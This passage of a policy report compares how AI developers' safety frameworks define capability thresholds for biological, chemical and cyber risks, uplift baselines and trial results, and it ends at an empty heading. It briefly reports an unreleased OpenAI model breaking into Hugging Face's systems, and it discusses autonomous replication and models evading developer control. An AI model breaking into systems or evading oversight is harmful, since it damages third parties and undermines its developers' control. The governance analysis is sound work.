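# Do AI developers' capability thresholds agree? Biological, cyber and autonomy limits compared across safety frameworks

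## Capability thresholds and the frameworks that contain them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and handles severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several other companies have each written one. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller argument that the model is safe. The frameworks tend to cover the same areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems or greatly speed up that work.

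Each company uses its own terms for its thresholds. OpenAI has High and Critical tiers, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and Anthropic for some years tied its thresholds to numbered AI Safety Levels. So when two developers each announce that a new model falls below their threshold for biological weapons, readers cannot tell from the announcements whether both have ruled out the same thing. California now requires large developers to publish how they define such thresholds, but companies still choose the thresholds themselves.

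### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, shows how its framework works. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, 15 April 2025) covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two tiers, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical when they open a new route with no ready precedent. For a High model, OpenAI must have suitable security controls in place during development and working safeguards before deployment. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

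OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in its model Astra. OpenAI could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, but it had not shown that the model was above it. A developer that treats a model as over a threshold on those grounds is making a precautionary determination.

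OpenAI paused some work before the threshold finding was firm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, from later that month, reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to ready models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, and many Astra and cyber-related research jobs had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard. It is hard to say how much of this the threshold alone caused, because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening.

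OpenAI made its firm determination on 1 September. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without human direction. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, a designation that required stronger safeguards.

People at the company reached the verdict by interpreting the test scores, as is usual. Anthropic's 2023 policy was more mechanical and relied on evaluations specified in advance. The company dropped this approach in October 2024 because fixed tests can miss emerging risks or raise the alarm too early, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, Anthropic moves further from fixed tests, writing that it cannot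 yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It also concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

Tests can understate a model's capabilities. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists evaluations that lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability. These included best-of-N, in which testers sample many answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial underestimation to be low. Still, two companies with identical thresholds could reach different verdicts on identical models because one tested more thoroughly.

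### Risk thresholds, alert thresholds and safeguard standards

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, while a risk threshold is a level of harm judged intolerable, such as a given yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Tests can't measure that chance directly, because it depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed, how much damage each success would do and how well the safeguards hold. Developers therefore use capability as a proxy for risk. Google DeepMind states this link in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), which describes a critical capability level (CCL) as a level at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

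A model can thus cross a capability threshold while the risk stays tolerable, because the safeguards may work. Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. Under version 3.4, each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and separately discuss whether Anthropic believes its models have crossed the thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the August 2026 report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold".

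An alert threshold is a test result that prompts only closer study. Developers set it below the level of ability that worries them, so that they have time to prepare. Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint" for the same ability. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up work on safeguards, but the higher standard would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic explained that it had come to believe that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the stricter safeguards. Two frameworks can therefore both list "autonomous replication" even if one requires stronger protection at that threshold and the other requires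 more testing.

A safeguard standard is the set of protections a developer must have in place once a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are safeguard standards. Under version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic is to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, bounties for anyone who finds a way around the defences, and security controls.

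Anthropic's thresholds now bind it to safeguards much less firmly than they once did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of 14 May 2025, presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable. Since version 3.0 of February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others went ahead.

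Version 3.4 retains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. One applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Another applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. OpenAI's Version 2 ties its requirement for safeguards to the tier itself, so the two companies could define a threshold identically and still commit to different actions.

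### Four kinds of threshold

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. OpenAI's describe what a model can do, either alone or when someone uses it. Under Version 2, a model is High in biology and chemistry if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices (people with some basic training in a relevant field) produce a known biological or chemical threat. To apply this threshold, OpenAI has to determine how much the model helps such people, but not how many of them would want to build a weapon or how many victims there would be.

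Google DeepMind's threshold for the same danger turns on added harm. Under version 3.0 a model reaches the CCL if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift (an improvement in their chance of completing a harmful task) that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

A model that doubles an attack's chance of success doubles expected harm if the other two factors stay fixed. If almost nobody would attempt the attack, even a large improvement in skill adds little expected harm. Google DeepMind therefore has to make assumptions about the world outside the laboratory, which it builds into "reference scenarios". It starts from the paths to severe harm and defines each CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one, so its staff end up testing ability,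 as OpenAI's do.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as excerpted in METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025; latest edition December 2025), lists catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could cause them. In one scenario, small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, the company undertakes to stop development. Below this critical level are high and moderate levels, which depend on how much the model helps someone towards the scenario.

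Under the plain meaning of "uniquely", a model that makes an attack much easier does not reach the threshold if the attacker could have carried it out by other means. If those means include a rival's model, the threshold becomes harder to reach as dangerous capabilities spread through the industry, and the second company to build a dangerous model is less accountable under it than the first.

xAI relies on scores. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets numerical conditions for deploying a system. One is that the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, a category that covers requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. For loss of control, the condition is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model will state what it does not believe when someone puts it under pressure. The attraction is obvious: an outsider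 with access to the system and the questions could repeat the test. But neither number measures dangerous ability. A model could know exactly how to make a pathogen and pass the first test because it refuses to explain. A model could score well on honesty and still be able to evade its developer's control. In the terms used above, these are closer to safeguard standards than to capability thresholds.

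OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could agree on all the facts about a model and still reach different verdicts under their frameworks. For example, a hypothetical model without safeguards might give a biology undergraduate real help in producing a known pathogen, at a time when a competitor's model gives the same help. On a plain reading of the texts, OpenAI would have to call the model High. Google DeepMind would first need to judge whether the help adds up to severe expected harm. Meta could argue that the model doesn't uniquely enable anything, because the competitor's model gives the same help. xAI could meet its 1-in-20 condition for deployment once the model refused nearly all the relevant questions.

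Anthropic's thresholds fit none of these descriptions neatly. Its weapons thresholds in version 3.4 describe ability, much as OpenAI's do. Its threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" covers systems that might pursue aims their developers did not intend. This threshold depends partly on whether people rely heavily on the systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by handing more work to a model it already had. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on how fast AI as a whole is progressing, which no test of a single model can establish.

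### How the frameworks came about

METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year, and later wrote that it had hoped to offer an example others might draw on. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a "Beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as a living document. Google DeepMind released the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

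The thresholds have kept changing since. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split that threshold in two and added another for helping state weapons programmes. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both revised the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Any comparison of two companies' thresholds therefore applies only to the versions compared.

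### The Seoul commitments

Before May 2024, only a few laboratories had chosen to write safety frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. Under these voluntary commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

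The clause on thresholds requires each signatory to set out the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The signatory must then assess whether a model has breached that threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. It should define its thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, and keep them in line with international agreements to which that government is party. It should also explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. Further clauses require it to say how it will keep risk within the thresholds and what it will do if a model exceeds them. In the extreme case, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

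The thresholds that companies agreed to set at Seoul are risk thresholds, since the test is whether a risk is intolerable. But a note to the clause lets companies define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached them. The signatories did not agree on a common list of dangers, level of harm or set of tests, so the text permits the differences among the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

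The clause on the extreme case is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later policy. Anthropic signed a commitment to hold back a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, but under the policy it adopted in 2026, it cannot promise to meet its own industry-wide recommendations alone. The two may still be compatible, because the commitments let each company decide where intolerable risk begins.

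Developers have done better at publishing frameworks than at agreeing on thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver published frameworks before 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 followed around the time of the Paris summit, when xAI released a draft that it finalized in August 2025. By December 2025, METR's survey listed twelve companies with published policies, including NVIDIA, and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The list did not include six of the original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), nor did it include 01.AI or MiniMax.

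### Versions in force

OpenAI's framework is the least settled. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Axios noted that most of the document dates back to 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by 1 December 2026, so Version 2 still applies. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) had also issued a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its approach to Californian and European rules, but it says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation. The table shows the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025, and they may have been revised since.

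| Developer | Framework | First published | Latest version identified | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (Beta) | Version 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite under way | December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | December 2025 |
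| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 |

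## The baseline against which a model's help is measured

Most weapons thresholds depend on how much a model helps someone beyond what that person could have done without it. A baseline is the set of tools a developer assumes the person already has. Developers have chosen different baselines, and for some thresholds they have chosen none. The choice can determine whether a given model crosses a threshold.

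### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Suppose that a share p₀ of people succeed at a task with the baseline tools alone, and a share p₁ succeed when they also have the model. There are two common ways to express the uplift:

uplift as a ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀

Measuring uplift as a ratio or as a difference can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that lifts success from 0.1% to 1% gives tenfold uplift but adds less than one percentage point, while one that lifts it from 40% to 60% gives only 1.5-fold uplift but adds twenty points. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers should state added risk as a difference, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Ratios remain popular, probably because they seem easier to carry over from a laboratory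 exercise to a real attack whose success rate nobody knows. Magic, a signatory of the Seoul commitments, wrote a ratio into its cyberattack threshold, which treats a model as critical if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold (wording reproduced in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

The baseline success rate also limits how large uplift can be when it is measured as a ratio. If more than 50% of people already succeed at a task without the model, no model can double their success rate. A developer that looks for twofold uplift will therefore never find it on a task that easy.

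Neither formula gives a number until someone fixes p₀. And a full estimate of harm needs more than p₀. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the harm that AI adds through one route of attack as a change in expected harm:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N stands for attempts a year, P for the chance of success and h for damage per success, with 0 marking the baseline and 1 the world with AI. A model could raise the total by tempting more people to try, even if it made none of them more likely to succeed. Experiments on uplift measure only the change in P, or some stand-in for it, so N and h have to come from elsewhere. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes its baseline estimates from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which domain experts then review. It notes that the approach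 carries over less neatly to loss of control, since there is no history of AI systems escaping control without AI.

### The baselines that developers state

| Developer and threshold | Version | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, all misuse thresholds | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No generative AI |
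| Anthropic, novel weapons | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | None stated |
| Amazon, weapons and cyberattack | February 2025 | Other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft, all tracked capabilities | February 2025 | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
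| Meta, all threat scenarios | February 2025 | Everything except the model in question |

The first three rows fix the baseline in the past. OpenAI uses 2021 in its biology threshold and again, as an example, in its test for which dangers to track. That test requires that nobody could cause the harm with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI". This wording suggests that 2021 stands for the time before useful chatbots, although early language models did exist then.

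Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the successor to version 3.0, gives the baseline in a footnote to the word "additional" in its weapons threshold. The footnote also applies to the company's other misuse thresholds, including those for cyberattack and harmful manipulation. In practice, this baseline is probably much the same as OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is met when a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Here too the baseline is in a footnote, which explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best models of 2023. This baseline is higher than Google DeepMind's, because chatbots were already in wide use that year and anything they could do does not count toward the threshold. For its lower threshold, on known weapons, Anthropic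 requires that the model "significantly help" but does not say compared with what.

OpenAI leaves similar gaps. It states no baseline for its Critical tier in biology or for its two cyberattack tiers, which Anterola and colleagues list as specifying no counterfactual. The omission for cyberattack may be deliberate, since a threshold such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws without human intervention" concerns what the model does alone. But the High tier for cyberattack depends on removing "existing bottlenecks", and OpenAI doesn't give a date for "existing". It does give a baseline year, 2024, for its measure of faster AI research.

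In the last three rows, the baseline can change as other tools become available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) collects the wording as it stood in October 2025. Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's appendix confirms that "uniquely" takes rivals' models into account, because a model is critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Amazon's wording leaves unclear whether other models count. A downloadable chatbot is a publicly available tool, but the only example Amazon gives is internet search.

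Williams and colleagues also list a developer's own previous model and unaided human performance as possible baselines. In some of Meta's cyber scenarios, the baseline is the black-market price of an attack, and the attack counts if AI can carry it out for much less. That baseline also shifts, since cheap AI tools would presumably push the price down.

### One model and three answers

In this invented example, novices who attempt a dangerous laboratory task succeed 4% of the time with the tools of 2021, 8% with the best models of 2023 and 20% with the best open-weight models available today. With a developer's new model, they succeed 24% of the time. The developer treats twofold uplift as the sign that the model needs stronger safeguards.

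| Baseline | Success at baseline | Success with the new model | Ratio | Difference | Twofold uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 24% | 6 | 20 points | Yes |
| Best models of 2023 | 8% | 24% | 3 | 16 points | Yes |
| Today's open-weight models | 20% | 24% | 1.2 | 4 points | No |

The model and the people are the same in each row, and no test result is in dispute. Yet the developer finds the model far over the threshold using the first baseline and well under it using the last.

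Using differences instead of ratios doesn't help much, because the result still depends on the baseline. If 100 people a year attempted the task, the new model would add 20 successes relative to the first baseline, 16 relative to the second and 4 relative to the third. A developer that set its threshold at 10 extra successes would, as before, find that the model crossed it against the first two baselines but not the third.

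OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use the words "meaningful", "additional" and "significantly" in their weapons thresholds, rather than a figure such as "twofold". A developer must therefore choose for itself both the baseline and how much uplift over it counts before it can judge whether an experiment's result meets the threshold. Publishing only the amount of uplift would tell outsiders very little, because they would not know what it was measured against.

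### The dispute over moving baselines

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline, such as "2023-level technology", excludes modern AI systems. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

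The case for a post-AI baseline is that it isolates what one release changes. In the invented example, anyone attempting the task can already download a model that gives a 20% chance of success. Withholding the developer's new model keeps that chance from rising by 4 points, but it doesn't undo the 16 points that today's open-weight models add over the tools of 2021. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing an open model adds minimal risk if the model merely reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate biologists, so it seems odd to impose them where they prevent almost nothing.

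The baseline rises with each release. Suppose that each new model has 1.2 times the success rate of the one before, starting from 4%. No model comes near twofold uplift over its predecessor, but the success rate more than doubles after four releases and reaches almost 25% after ten. Every developer could truthfully report that its model added little. Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which each model looks incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) illustrates the same worry with a frog in slowly heating water.

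Koessler and colleagues point out that a company's baseline could include only its competitors' models or its own as well. If it includes the company's own, each release raises the baseline for the next. They add that a company might even count the models it expects its competitors to release, in which case every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models, rather than with the web, can be valuable, but it rejects justifying one open-weight release by the last as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

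Defenders of the post-AI baseline can answer that none of this makes their arithmetic wrong. If the dangerous model really is out there, then withholding a similar one really does prevent little. I.e. the complaint is about the sum of everyone's decisions, which no single developer controls. Williams and colleagues agree that the reasoning is intuitive, but they identify three conditions that must hold before a second dangerous model adds nothing to the risk of misuse:

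- People who want to do harm must know about the first model. They may not, and may simply use whichever chatbot is best known.
- They must be able to switch to it easily. A downloadable model may need hardware and skills that a commercial chatbot doesn't.
- The two models must be no more useful together than apart.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. For loss of control, two models that each carried a 1% chance of disaster would be roughly twice as dangerous as one.

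Other industries mostly don't reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also draw an analogy from liability law, in which a miner works at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each owner can say that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

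A pre-AI baseline avoids the creep but becomes less informative over time. In the invented example, today's open-weight models already give fivefold uplift over the tools of 2021. Before long, every competent new model will cross a threshold measured from 2021, so crossing it will be weak evidence that a particular model adds any new danger. This is a reason to add higher tiers rather than move the baseline, because a developer that moves the baseline loses track of the total uplift.

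A developer can use both baselines at different stages. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. It considers other companies' public models only afterwards, when it judges how much risk remains and which safeguards are adequate. This order seems better to me than Meta's, because the developer must admit that its model is dangerous before it can argue that others are equally dangerous. The developer could still give that argument too much weight.

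### What the trials compared

An uplift trial compares the performance of people given a model with that of people given only the baseline tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial with real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone through five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to work out which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

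The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the LLM group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 and a difference of minus 1.4 percentage points. By this measure, the models appeared to give no uplift.

But so few people finished that the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial can't exclude a twofold effect, which would have meant about ten completions in the LLM group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the data. They estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all.

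Other results also suggested modest help. The LLM group did better at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. With a baseline of 55.3%, the ratio of the two success rates could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone in the LLM group had succeeded.

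The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Both findings may soon be out of date. The trial is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence about models released since.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights that tested planning rather than laboratory work (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Participants with a little relevant education wrote plans for attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group planned only without the model, and a third only with it. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness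 and chance of success, without knowing which group had written each one.

The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although in other areas some plans written with the model's help earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction. An impressive answer doesn't by itself show uplift, because the person might have found the same information by searching. The half of the study about revising plans is harder to interpret because no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra day of work.

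Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. There was no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans.

| Trial | What the control group could use | Stated baseline it matches |
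|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | The internet of 2025, with LLMs blocked | Google DeepMind's; close to OpenAI's |
| Gupta and colleagues | A traditional search engine | Google DeepMind's; close to OpenAI's; Amazon's only if "existing tools" excludes chatbots |
| RAND | The internet of 2023 | Google DeepMind's; close to OpenAI's |

The match with OpenAI's baseline is close but not exact, because nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021 without the material posted since. Even in the trial by Hong and colleagues, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, although excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

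Amazon's case is unusual because Gupta and colleagues define uplift as the improvement over "other publicly available research or tools", but their control group had no chatbot of any kind. If open-weight models help with such plans, the trial overstates uplift by that definition. Overstating uplift is the safer error, but another company could use the same definition, give its control group an open-weight model and measure less uplift.

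None of the three trials gave its control group the best models of 2023, as Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons would suggest, or today's open-weight models, as Microsoft's would. The RAND result partly makes up for the lack of a control group with 2023 models. If those models added little to what the internet already offered, a control group with only the internet is a fair substitute, and the baselines of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are nearly the same in practice. However, fifteen teams are too few to establish this, and RAND tested planning rather than the design of novel agents. The same reasoning can't justify substituting an internet-only control group for one with open-weight models, because those models keep improving.

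Anthropic has run its own trials with experts. According to second-hand accounts, two of them found uplift of 1.82 and 1.97 times, and the company treated a twofold uplift as a warning sign. These figures are unconfirmed. They also fit poorly with what Gupta and colleagues report, since they describe earlier Anthropic assessments as expert judgement without control groups, though the two accounts may concern different exercises. If the 1.97 figure is right, a control group score 1.5% lower in relative terms would have raised the result to two.

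## Biological and chemical weapons thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people of modest skill or means make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic calls it CB-1, OpenAI calls it High, and Google DeepMind, which has no other threshold in this area, calls it CBRN uplift level 1. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold, called CB-2 and Critical respectively, mainly for models that could help skilled people make a new kind of weapon.

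### The lower tier

The table compares the lower tier part by part. The CB-1 column follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI is rewriting the framework that defines its tiers, but it was still using them on 5 November 2026, when it rated a hacking model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
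|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.0, September 2025; baseline from 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Who gets help | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Known chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
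| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" assistance compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to add expected harm compared with a world without generative AI |
| Help to do what | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Create the threat | Carry out a reference scenario |
| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None in the threshold itself | "Severe scale" |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same person in their thresholds, someone with a little scientific training, while Google DeepMind describes someone with few resources. Training and resources often go together, but a microbiologist working alone with little money fits only Google DeepMind's description, and a rich group with only basic training fits only the other two.

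OpenAI's High threshold covers only known threats. Anthropic's heading for CB-1 includes the term "non-novel", but the definition below it covers any chemical or biological weapon that could do enough damage. This discrepancy probably matters little, since a model that could guide an undergraduate to a new pathogen would presumably also have passed the upper threshold.

The frameworks are much vaguer about how much help a model must provide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 100 novices tried each year, a model at the lower figure would lead to about one success a century, and a model at the higher figure would lead to 100 a year. OpenAI could call both models High, or only the more dangerous one, without contradicting its framework.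 Anthropic's "significantly help" is unclear in the same way. Google DeepMind's wording avoids the problem in principle, since expected harm depends on how many attempts succeed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (14 May 2025) included a test for the forerunner of CB-1 in an appendix. Evaluators were to compare what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The imagined attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Version 3.4 has no such test for CB-1.

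Anthropic also acknowledged in 2025 that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen safeguards, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Secrecy is reasonable because attackers could use a public list to learn what to look for. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether developers' working definitions are closer together or further apart than their published ones.

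The level of harm is also hard to compare. Across its whole framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gives no figure for CB-1. Elsewhere in version 3.4, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. If Anthropic applied that standard to CB-1, an attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe enough for OpenAI's framework but not for CB-1. Anthropic probably doesn't intend to apply it, because it reserves the comparison with COVID-19 for CB-2, but the definition of CB-1 doesn't rule it out.

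Chemical weapons get less attention than the headings suggest. OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biological tests because it thinks biological weapons could do more harm, and it treats the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was strong in chemistry but weak in biology could therefore stay below the High threshold even after its chemistry capabilities had reached it.

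### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Google DeepMind is now the only one of the three whose main weapons threshold includes radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* grouped these with chemical and biological threats in one tracked category. Version 2 moved radiological and nuclear threats to a "Research Category", OpenAI's name for dangers it studies without setting tiers. If a model could help with such weapons, OpenAI would heighten its safeguards in consultation with the US government, taking account of classification rules. Those rules may partly explain the move, since a company can't easily test for knowledge it isn't allowed to hold.

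Anthropic later made a similar change. Its 2025 thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The corresponding thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) mention only chemical and biological weapons.

### The upper tier

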